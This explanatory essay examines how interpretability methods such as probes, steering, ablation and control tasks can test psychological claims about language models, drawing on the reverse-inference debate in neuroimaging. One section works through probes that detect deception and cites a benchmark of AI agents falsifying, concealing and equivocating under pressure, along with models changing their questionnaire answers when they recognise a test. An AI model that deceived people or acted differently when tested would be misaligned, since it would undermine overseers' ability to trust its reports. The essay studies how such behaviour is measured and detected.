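# Checking behavioral findings about language models against interpretability evidence

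## What does it mean to check a model's behavior against its internals?

Model psychology studies language models with the methods psychologists use on people. Researchers give a model questions and tasks and use its answers to infer something they cannot observe, such as a trait, an emotion or a bias. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave an anxiety questionnaire to OpenAI's GPT-4. Its reported anxiety rose after traumatic stories and fell part of the way back after mindfulness exercises. GPT-4 may have been in an internal state that works somewhat like anxiety, it may have been imitating the way frightened people write, or it may have picked up a cue in the prompt about which answers fit.

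Because a language model is a computer program, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while it answers, change them, and see what happens to the answer. This field is called interpretability. Its results might confirm, narrow, or overturn a conclusion drawn from behavior. Researchers can make these checks without settling whether models feel anything, because the three explanations of GPT-4's scores imply different things about the computation.

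### Three explanations for one score

The questionnaire was the twenty-item state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) discuss the result in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Given the items alone, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates no or low anxiety in people. It scored in the high range after a story about something like a car accident or a military ambush, and in between when a relaxation text followed the story. They object that GPT-4 learned from a large share of all published text, including clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, and that such text describes how people answer anxiety questions after a trauma and after relaxing. A model that extrapolates from it would produce both the rise and the fall without any process that resembles anxiety.

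GPT-4 can imitate anxiety. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers instructed GPT-4 to mimic an anxious state in conversations with human participants, and it wrote far more negative messages than when they told it to mimic a non-anxious one (an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations). But imitation may be hard to separate from internal state. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, showing that a model is playing a character leaves open whether it internally represents the character's anxiety in a way that affects what the character does next, or just produces anxious sentences.

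Cues in the prompt can also change scores a lot. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), ChatGPT scored at the top of the PSWQ, a questionnaire about worry, in one condition where the items came one at a time, and near the bottom when it saw the whole questionnaire at once. The study links such drops to the model recognizing the test. Google's Gemini stayed near the top even when it saw the whole questionnaire, so recognition doesn't lower every model's score. Still, it is hard to treat ChatGPT's worry as a stable property when its score depends so much on how the test is presented.

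Clinicians face the same problem, since a low score on a memory test can reflect memory loss, poor concentration, a refusal to engage, or deliberate underperformance. Neuropsychologists therefore check for faking separately, for instance with a recognition test that offers two options per question. Someone who scores far below chance on it almost certainly knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Schulz and Scheuber apply the same rule to machines, requiring a separate indicator for every rival explanation that doesn't depend on the score. They audited 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one, and none had ruled out extrapolation from training text as an explanation. Measurements from inside the model are an obvious candidate for the missing indicator.

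### What model psychologists measure

A construct is an unobserved property, such as risk-taking or desperation, that researchers infer from several measurements. The two most important kinds of behavioral measurement are self-report, which is what a model says about itself in a questionnaire, a rating or free text, and task behavior, which is what it does in a task. If a model rates itself as cautious and then bets everything on a losing slot machine, its self-report and task behavior conflict.

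The idea of pairing behavioral measurements with a look inside the model dates back to at least November 2023, when a LessWrong post, the *preface to the sequence on llm psychology*, compared the study of models to psychology and neuroscience, which approach people from the outside and the inside. *A brief(ish) introduction to LM psychology* (2026), a post from the research group ACS, gives a more developed account of the field. It points out that everyone who asks what an AI "knows" or "wants" is already psychologizing, and describes the field as doing so deliberately. It gives two reasons to expect the approach to work. Models learn to predict human text, which pushes them to model the minds that produced it. Also, some features of minds seem to be good solutions in general, so different kinds of training may arrive at them separately.

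The same post advises readers to take models "seriously but not literally". Its example is the simulated exit interview, in which a model describes how meaningful its conversations during deployment were, although the instance being interviewed had no access to them. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, thinks the current language for describing models is probably holding the science back and prefers the term "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside the AI that influence its actions. Under that definition, a claim about a model's psychology is already a claim about its internals.

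### Activations, the residual stream and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a large model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, so the vector for the word "it" can come to include information about what "it" refers to. A second step then processes each vector separately.

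Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

h after the layer = h before the layer + the layer's output

This running vector h is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Later layers read what earlier layers have written to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

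A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer and token while it processes text. Its weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The ambush story changed GPT-4's activations but not its weights, so whatever state the story produced would have been gone in a new conversation, as Schulz and Scheuber note.

A vector with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space that someone proposes to stand for a construct. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the more of the construct is supposedly present. A given construct may not have such an arrow, but the *brief(ish) introduction* summarizes recent work as finding that characters and their mental states often have one, mostly in the middle layers.

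### The arithmetic of reading and changing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction starts with contrast prompts, two sets of prompts meant to differ only in the construct. A researcher who wants a direction for anxiety might write some passages about anxious people and matching passages about calm ones. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

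d = (mean of h over the anxious prompts) − (mean of h over the calm prompts)

Dividing d by its length gives the difference-of-means direction v, a vector of length 1 that points the same way as d. Three operations use v.

- **Probe score:** s = h · v. Multiply h and v entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the projection of h onto v, or how far h lies along the direction. A probe is any simple readout of this sort, usually linear, that estimates a property from activations.
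- **Steering:** h′ = h + αv. Add a multiple of the direction while the model runs. The number α sets the dose, and a negative α pushes the other way.
- **Removal:** h′ = h − (h · v)v. Subtract the component of h that lies along v and leave everything at right angles to it alone. Another name for this is ablation.

A two-dimensional example shows how they work. Suppose two anxious prompts give the activations (5, 7) and (7, 7), and two calm prompts give (2, 3) and (4, 3). The means are (6, 7) and (3, 3), so d = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The anxious mean has a probe score of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 7 = 9.2, and the calm mean has a score of 4.2. Now suppose a new prompt gives the activation h = (5, 5).

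| Operation on h = (5, 5) | New activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Steering with α = 2 | (6.2, 6.6) | 9.0 |
| Removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Adding a vector of length 2 at right angles to v | (6.6, 3.8) | 7.0 |

The new prompt scores 7.0, slightly closer to the anxious mean than to the calm mean of 4.2. Steering raises the score by exactly α. Removal sets it to zero, which is well below the calm mean in this example, so removal doesn't put the model in the same state as reading something calm.

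The last row of the table resembles a random-direction control, in which the researcher repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal size. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to v, so it disturbs the model but barely changes the probe score. In a real experiment, the altered activation then passes through the remaining layers, and the researcher examines what the model writes. If the random vector changes the answers as much as v does, the change is not evidence about anxiety in particular.

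Researchers can also look for directions without choosing a construct first, by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions, or features, drawn from a large set. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, caution that the same activity can be broken into parts in other ways.

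### Validity as an argument

A probe score of 7.0 and a questionnaire total both have to be interpreted, and psychologists call the support for an interpretation validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) sets out the modern view that validity is an argument, built on accumulated evidence, for one particular interpretation of a test's scores, rather than a property of the test itself. So a questionnaire that is valid for people isn't thereby valid for a language model, since a new kind of respondent can change what the score means. For example, a person's agreement with "I worry about the future" presupposes a self that lasts and a future in which things can go badly for it, and nobody has established that current models have either.

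Lin adds a stricter condition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues. A measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Good statistics on the answers alone can't show this, because the condition is about how the attribute produces the answer. Researchers can inspect that process in a language model in a way they never could in a person.

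Part of the evidence for what a score measures is how it relates to other scores. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If a model's anxiety rating measures anxiety, it should rise and fall with anxious behavior in a task. Discriminant validity is a lack of agreement between measures of constructs that should differ. An anxiety score that rises and falls with scores for anger, boredom and grief is probably measuring general negative tone.

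Scores can agree for the wrong reason, such as a shared way of measuring, which is called method variance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes personality questionnaires whose items, when models answered them, grouped mostly by whether agreeing counted for or against the trait, rather than by the trait itself. Models have also endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A tendency to agree with any statement would produce this, and it would also make two unrelated questionnaires correlate.

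How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Under the workflow, any description of a model in psychological terms requires reliability and convergent and discriminant evidence. Interventions on the model's internals are required only for the claim that its processes resemble human ones. That seems a little too lenient for some claims in between. A researcher needs no internal evidence to say "GPT-4 gives high anxiety ratings after reading about an ambush." But "GPT-4 gave a worse answer because it was anxious" attributes the answer to an internal cause, even though it makes no claim about human minds, and behavior alone usually can't rule out other causes.

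### Why independent errors matter

Triangulation means measuring one construct by several methods that go wrong in different ways. The methods support each other to the extent that their errors are independent. Bayes's rule, the rule for updating a belief on evidence, shows how much this matters. In odds form it reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result if the construct is present) / P(result if the construct is absent)

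The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a questionnaire gives an "anxious" result in 80% of the cases where a model has the construct and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. An "anxious" result then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A researcher who started at even odds would now put the odds that the model has the construct at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

If an equally accurate probe makes errors independently of the questionnaire, a second "anxious" result multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the probe only repeats whatever the questionnaire found, its result was certain in advance, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Partial dependence lowers the odds quickly. If the probe copies the questionnaire half the time and is independent otherwise, both come out "anxious" in 72% of cases with the construct and 12% of cases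 without it. The odds then rise only from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, well under half of the gain from an independent probe.

The questionnaire and the probe must make independent errors, but their results need not be independent. Two good measures of anxiety will often agree because both respond to anxiety. Among models that have the construct, a miss by the questionnaire should not make a miss by the probe more likely, and the same should hold for false alarms among models without it. A probe can easily fail this test, for instance if the researcher built it from prompts that resemble the questionnaire.

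Researchers also need to think about their priors. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, offer a Bayesian framework for inference from behavior, which makes no assumption about the kind of system being studied. They argue that a model's umwelt, the way it perceives and interacts with its world, should shape both researchers' priors about its cognition and the tasks they give it.

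By this rule, the rise in GPT-4's anxiety score after the ambush story is weak evidence that the model was anxious. A rise is likely if the story put GPT-4 into an anxious state, but about as likely if GPT-4 was extrapolating from text about frightened people. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is close to 1, so ten more questionnaires of the same kind would each multiply the odds by roughly 1. An internal measurement helps only if the explanations predict different values for it. Finding an active "anxiety" direction might not be enough, because a model writing an anxious character could well activate the same direction. Inferring anxiety from that direction would be a reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is at work because activity associated with it is present.

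### What each kind of evidence sees and misses

How independent the errors are depends on where each method is blind.

Self-report is easy to collect and can address any construct that has a name. The *brief(ish) introduction* relays the view that simply asking a model what it is thinking about is quite a powerful baseline. But self-report misses states that the model doesn't put into words. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers steered models along a direction for pain and asked them how they felt. At a strong dose, one version of a seven-billion-parameter model named pain in 2.2% of trials. When an unsteered model read the same kind of answers, presented as a stranger's text, it recognized pain in 79%. This was the widest gap among five configurations, and the reader's lowest recognition rate was 15%. The gap is partly due to the steered model often abandoning the question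 at this dose and writing in a despairing voice. The reader also labeled many of the pain-steered answers as sadness, up to 73% in one configuration, which raises the question of whether the direction represents pain specifically (its discriminant validity).

Task behavior doesn't depend on how a model describes itself, and it is usually what people care about. Its weakness is that many different processes can produce the same action. Lin's workflow paper cites a test of whether GPT-4 could follow another person's false belief. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on one version, but its accuracy dropped to zero when the testers changed an object *in* a box to an object *on* a box. The high score therefore didn't come from the ability the test was supposed to measure.

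A probe can detect information that never appears in the text. As Hu and colleagues stress, this shows only that the information is recoverable from the activations, and a model can carry information that it never uses for the task. Steering and removal go further by showing that changing a component changes the behavior, but they still leave open what the component does. After a removal, other parts of the model may partly compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant. A large effect may come from disrupting the model in general. In a list of open problems reproduced in the *brief(ish) introduction*, the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey calls the science of steering immature and says that the usual practice of adding one constant vector at every token tends to damage the model.

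Lindsey also separates "mind-reading", or finding out what a model represents, from "why" questions about what caused it to act as it did. Researchers are much better at mind-reading. They can often tell that a model is aware of being tested, but have far more trouble telling whether that awareness changed what it did.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue in *Reify This* that interpretability rests on reification, the mistake of treating abstractions and statistical artifacts as concrete things. This criticism applies to the vector v in the worked example, which is the difference between two averages and was named "anxiety" by whoever wrote the prompts. It applies equally to a questionnaire total, so it gives no reason to prefer behavioral evidence. A researcher who wants to call either measure "anxiety" has to show that it predicts something about prompts and tasks that weren't used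 to produce it.

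## When does an active representation show that a mental process is at work?

Reverse inference was a problem in brain imaging well before anyone looked for an anxiety direction in a language model. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of local brain activity while a person does a task. The usual inference from such data runs forward, from a mental process to the brain area that should become active when the process is at work. In 2006 Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of arguments that run backward:

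1. Area Z was active while people did task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using process X.
3. Therefore, people use process X when they do task A.

In one of his examples, researchers scanned people who could punish defectors in an economic game. Punishing defectors activated the dorsal striatum, an area associated with reward, and the researchers inferred that this punishment is rewarding. In another, rats showed more activity in the striatum while suckling pups than when given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

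This form of argument is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could have wet it. The argument would be valid only if area Z were active when process X is at work and at no other time. Poldrack still thought brain activity could be evidence for a mental process, and he used Bayes's rule to work out how strong that evidence is.

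The probability that process X is at work, given that the area is active, depends on the prior, which is how probable X was before the scan, and on selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active with X than without it. Activity in an area that responds to many processes is weak evidence for any one of them, even if the area responds reliably.

### The Broca's area calculation

Poldrack tried this on the familiar claim that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many of the comparisons showed activity inside a 20-millimeter cube in this area.

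| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%), a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Activity there would therefore raise a prior probability of language processing of 50% to 69%. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence.

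If we replace the illustrative even odds with a prior of 27%, the share of language comparisons in the database, the posterior is 166/365, or 45%. Poldrack expected priors to be low in practice, because researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task didn't directly manipulate.

He saw two ways to strengthen the inference. The first is to use a more selective measure. A 4-millimeter cube at the same spot had a ratio of 4.5, while a 40-millimeter cube had a ratio of only 1.7. The second is to raise the prior with behavioral evidence. For instance, one team inferred from brain activity that personal moral dilemmas engage emotion, and also found that people took longer to approve of the harmful act in those dilemmas. He added that inferring mental processes from behavior has the same weakness, so response times need to be selective too.

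### What the replies repaired

Most replies keep this kind of calculation but change what goes into it. *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, by Calzavarini and Cevolani, surveys several. The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed dropping the prior. On his account, activity supports process X over a specific rival Y if the area is active more often during X than during Y. Researchers then don't need the prior, which is the hardest number to estimate, and the area only has to distinguish two candidates. But the comparison shows only which of the two the activity favors, and both may be improbable.

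Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, instead calculated the probabilities within a single task. A brain area that responds to dozens of processes across the literature may respond to only one of the processes that a particular task could involve. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and pointed out that he had never called reverse inference wholly fallacious. He objected that researchers rarely have data from very similar tasks, and almost always use reverse inference where they don't know what to expect.

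Larger databases gave better estimates of selectivity. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011) introduced Neurosynth, which automatically extracts frequent terms and brain coordinates from published articles. It can compare how often a location is active in studies that use a word like "pain" and in studies that don't. In 2015 the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain.

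Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed. In *Still not selective*, he pointed out that "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies. With that as the prior, activity at even the most informative location in the brain raised the probability of pain to no more than about 20%, and in most of the cingulate area the probability stayed at or below 10%. With the 50% prior that the Neurosynth website used, the same data gave 70% to 90%. Lieberman and Eisenberger had relied on z-scores, which measure how confident one can be that an association exists at all, so a very high z-score is compatible with a low probability of pain. Yarkoni didn't think 3.5% was the true prior either, because the frequency of a word in papers doesn't measure how often the process occurs in people.

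Pattern decoding uses a classifier, a program that learns to distinguish mental states using activity at thousands of points in the brain rather than in a single area. Researchers train and test it within one experiment, so they don't have to rely on other studies to interpret an area's activity. In one experiment on heat, a classifier separated painful from nonpainful conditions with 93% sensitivity and specificity. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf accepts that such predictions work but doesn't accept that they reveal the process. A classifier will use any activity that improves its predictions, including activity in motor cortex that reflects only the physical response a task requires. He therefore distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which the activity is a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, in which the activity also carries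 out the process. For example, a brain signature of deception might be good evidence in court even if it has no part in producing the intent to deceive.

### A worked case: the deception direction

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a researcher finds a "deception" direction and counts it as active when the probe score passes some threshold. It is active in 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. If 1% of the model's answers are deceptive, then in 10,000 answers the direction is active in 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. So only about 8% of the answers with an active direction (90 of 1,080) are deceptive.

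This table shows the probability of deception for other base rates and false-positive rates, keeping the detection rate at 90%.

| Share of answers that are deceptive | 10% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row shows a typical test set, where half of the examples are deceptive. When deception is rare, a direction that looks 90% reliable on that test set is right about only 8% of the answers it flags as deceptive. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase that share only to 9%, while lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would increase it to 48%.

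Real probes can be much more selective than this one, but they then miss more cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, tested a probe for falsification on records of Google's Gemini at work. Its AUROC was 0.979, meaning a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. With the threshold set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of falsifications. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. If these rates held for single answers and 1% of answers were falsified, a flagged answer would have a 22% chance of being falsified at the looser threshold and 16% at the stricter one. The stricter threshold does worse because it halves the false positives but cuts the true detections by two-thirds.

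The probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's records. A hit is therefore evidence about what Gemini did, and only indirectly about any state inside Gemini. In Weiskopf's terms, this is a predictive inference.

An 8% chance that an answer is deceptive is far too low to call it deceptive, but it is eight times the base rate, so the transcript is worth reading. Calzavarini and Cevolani draw a similar distinction for brain imaging. In weak reverse inference, researchers pick out hypotheses worth testing, while in strong reverse inference they accept the best available explanation as true. An active direction can often support weak reverse inference, but strong reverse inference requires a known base rate and a low false-positive rate.

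### Where models resemble brains and where they are easier

Researchers choose the labels in both neuroimaging and interpretability. Poldrack complained that BrainMap's categories, such as "attention" and "language", were coarse compared with theories of cognition. "Deception" may also be too coarse, since it covers false statements, omissions and evasive answers. When *AgentDecept* combined its detectors for falsification, concealment and equivocation, the detection rate was 35.9% at a 2% false positive rate, well below the rate for falsification alone.

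Like brain areas, parts of a model respond to many things. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features in Google's Gemma-3-4B that appeared to represent reasoning. Some text that isn't reasoning strongly activated them, such as a plain sentence about the limits of older image-captioning models. Some paraphrases of reasoning failed to activate them, so these features seem to depend partly on wording. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) makes the more general point that being able to label a feature doesn't show that the label captures what the feature does in the computation.

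Models are much easier to measure than brains. An fMRI scan records blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, whereas a researcher with access to a model can record every activation at every layer and token. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that decoding these recordings is not trivial, although making them is. A researcher can also rerun a prompt through the same weights, changing only one word or one direction, but no one can return a person's brain to its state before a task. Removing a direction from a model takes a few lines of code and does no lasting damage.

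These advantages help most with estimating selectivity. Poldrack had to estimate it from whatever studies had been published, but a researcher with a model can run a hundred thousand ordinary prompts and count how often the direction is active. Poldrack's objection to Hutzler is also much weaker here, because a company whose model mostly writes code can measure false positives on coding tasks. The base rate is still hard to estimate. To learn how often a model deceives people, someone has to label answers as deceptive or not without relying on the probe, and access to the activations doesn't provide those labels.

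### Represented, used, and used for what

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argued that interpretability researchers were running into problems that neuroscientists had already worked on, including the one Poldrack identified. They mainly objected that, in many studies, researchers locate a component that affects a behavior without explaining what the component does. For example, finding the layers that carry factual information in a GPT model didn't mean that intervening on those layers would edit the facts effectively. They proposed explaining a behavior at several levels: what the system is doing and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. Speech researchers had long known which brain circuits were involved, but they understood what each part did only after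 someone proposed the computational steps.

Hu and colleagues break the path from observation to mechanism into steps, each with its own principle. One principle is to distinguish the information a system represents from the information it uses. Scientists can use activity in large parts of a person's visual system to decode the category of an object the person is looking at, but only some of those representations predict how the person will categorize it. Similarly, if researchers can read information about deception from a direction in a model's activations, they can test whether the model uses that information by changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected.

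Another principle is that removing a representation can show that it is causally relevant without showing what its causal role is. One example comes from the zebra finch, a songbird. When scientists briefly silence a certain song region, singing breaks down immediately. When they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits that depend on the region's input, so its effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does. Removing a direction from a model is closer to the sudden silencing, since the later layers have had no training without it. A large effect could therefore mean only that the direction supplies input those layers need to work normally.

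To find a representation's role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation the component performs and predict what an intervention should and shouldn't change. The deception direction could represent the model's plan to mislead the user, the topic of deception, or the falsity of a statement. In all three cases, it would be active in most lies. If it represents the topic, it should also be active when the model honestly summarizes a novel about a con man, and removing it should make the summary worse. If it represents falsity, it should be active when the model quotes a false claim to correct it, and less active when the model misleads someone using only true statements. If it represents a plan to mislead, it should be active in that last case but not in the summary or the correction. The dispute over a vector labeled "desperate" calls for the same kind of comparison.

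Such a test resembles forward inference, which Henson (2006) described in a companion to Poldrack's paper. In forward inference, researchers use qualitatively different patterns of activity to decide between competing theories. The test doesn't require an estimate of how often models deceive people, but it does require the researcher to have thought of the right theories.

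## What does it show that a probe can read a construct from activations?

In the last example, the deception direction was given. In practice, a researcher finds such a direction by training a probe on labeled text, and the researcher's choices in doing so affect what the score means.

### Training and testing a probe

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to distinguish surgeons' biographies from nurses', among other tasks. The steps are typical:

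1. Collect texts and label them. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 biographies, each with the label "surgeon" or "nurse".
2. Choose a layer and token. Klein ran open-weight models such as Qwen2.5-7B on each biography, recorded the residual stream at seven depths and averaged it over the tokens. Other researchers use only the last token.
3. Fit the readout. The simplest method is the difference of means. Another is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels. Both give a direction for scoring new texts.
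4. Test the probe on held-out texts. Researchers should choose the layer and settings on a separate development set, because choosing them on the test texts makes the result look too good.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Klein's best surgeon-nurse probes reached 0.998.

This shows at most that a linear readout can recover the occupation from these activations, for texts like the ones tested. The model computed the activations from the biography, so any information they contain about the person comes from the biography and the model's weights. The probe shows that the information about occupation is in an easily readable form.

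### Control tasks

Even this conclusion needs a check, because a flexible probe may learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

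| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The small neural network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it predicted random tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes the comparison between representations. Probes trained on layer 2 are hardly more accurate than probes trained on an untrained network, but they have more difficulty memorizing words, which suggests that they rely more on something ELMo learned about grammar.

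Low selectivity is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a probe is bad. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, which favors probes that only memorize. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had looked selective by another test scored 74.48% on random tags, which led the researchers to question whether success on a control task must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy as well as the accuracy itself.

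The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Activations from earlier positions did so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

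### Three further claims

A probe that passes these checks can recover information without memorizing it. Researchers often go on to make one of three stronger claims, each of which needs its own test:

- The score is insensitive to properties that merely correlate with the construct. To test this, change only the correlated property and see whether the score moves.
- The representation has the assumed linear form. To test this, check how much of the activations the construct explains, and whether the same direction works on a different kind of input.
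- The model uses the information. To test this, change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Klein shows why AUROC can't establish that a score is insensitive to a nuisance, a property that isn't the target but may be correlated with it. Let the target T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticizes it, and let the nuisance N be the same for the food. A score equal to T ranks every good-service review above every bad-service one, so its AUROC is 1. A score equal to T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 for good service and 0 or 0.5 for bad service, so its AUROC is also 1, even though it depends on whether the review praises the food.

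To test whether real probes do this, Klein trained them on data in which the nuisance matched the target 90% of the time, then edited test texts to change only the nuisance, such as by swapping a surgeon's pronouns and first name. Two language models judged most of the edits, and Klein kept only those that both accepted. The table shows how far the edits moved the score, as a percentage of the gap between the two target classes. It includes only probes statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC.

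| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 54–83% | 25–63% |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |

For some "service" probes, rewriting what a review said about the food had most of the effect on the probe's output that rewriting what it said about the service did. Picking the most accurate probe doesn't reliably avoid this problem, since the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

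The training data caused most of the problem. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. When Klein made both equally predictive in training, the probes became at least as sensitive to first-person wording as to negation. Training on data without the correlation mostly removed the net shift, but the shift was still as high as 28% for some service probes.

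Researchers can also estimate the nuisance direction and remove it before fitting the probe. When they included these corrected probes among the candidates and chose by performance on texts where target and nuisance disagree, Qwen's gender sensitivity fell from 22% to 3% and its food sensitivity from 69% to 34%. AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

Two other language models classified 12–22% of the accepted negation edits as changing the opinion or a fact, or breaking the text. But another result doesn't depend on edits. When mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people correlated with toxicity in training, the most accurate toxicity probes tended to give harmless comments about these groups higher scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

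An anxiety probe can have the same problem. If the anxious passages describe danger and the calm ones describe beaches, a probe for danger would do just as well on held-out passages of the same kind. The wording of the contrast prompts can matter in the same way. Klein's correction requires the researcher to identify and label the nuisance, so it doesn't protect against one that nobody thought of.

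### What circuit tracing finds behind probes

Tracing which features contribute to a probe's score can reveal unsuspected nuisance variables. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for Google's Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates part of each layer's computation using sparse features. Their probes for toxicity, sentiment and truthfulness were 90.0%, 80.1% and 88.2% accurate on held-out text.

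The probe's toxicity score depended heavily on two features in the first layer. One responded to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. The training data paired toxic sentences with polite rewrites on the same topic, which Palit and colleagues expected to isolate harmful intent. But polite rewrites also remove the swear words, so the pairs control for topic but not vocabulary. A probe like this might miss a politely worded threat.

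The sentiment probe was harder to explain. Its most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 prompts and about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. Another feature responded to superlatives, including those in proper names. In the truthfulness probe, an influential feature responded to place names. The training data included many statements about cities, such as the false statement that Osaka is Japan's capital, so part of the "truth" score may be specific to geography.

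These labels may also be unreliable, since the feature labeled "expletives and slurs" in the toxicity analysis is labeled "film-review register" in the sentiment analysis. Individual features also explained little of how the sentiment score varied between prompts. So the tracing is more useful for suggesting nuisances to test than for establishing what a probe measures.

### Is the representation linear?

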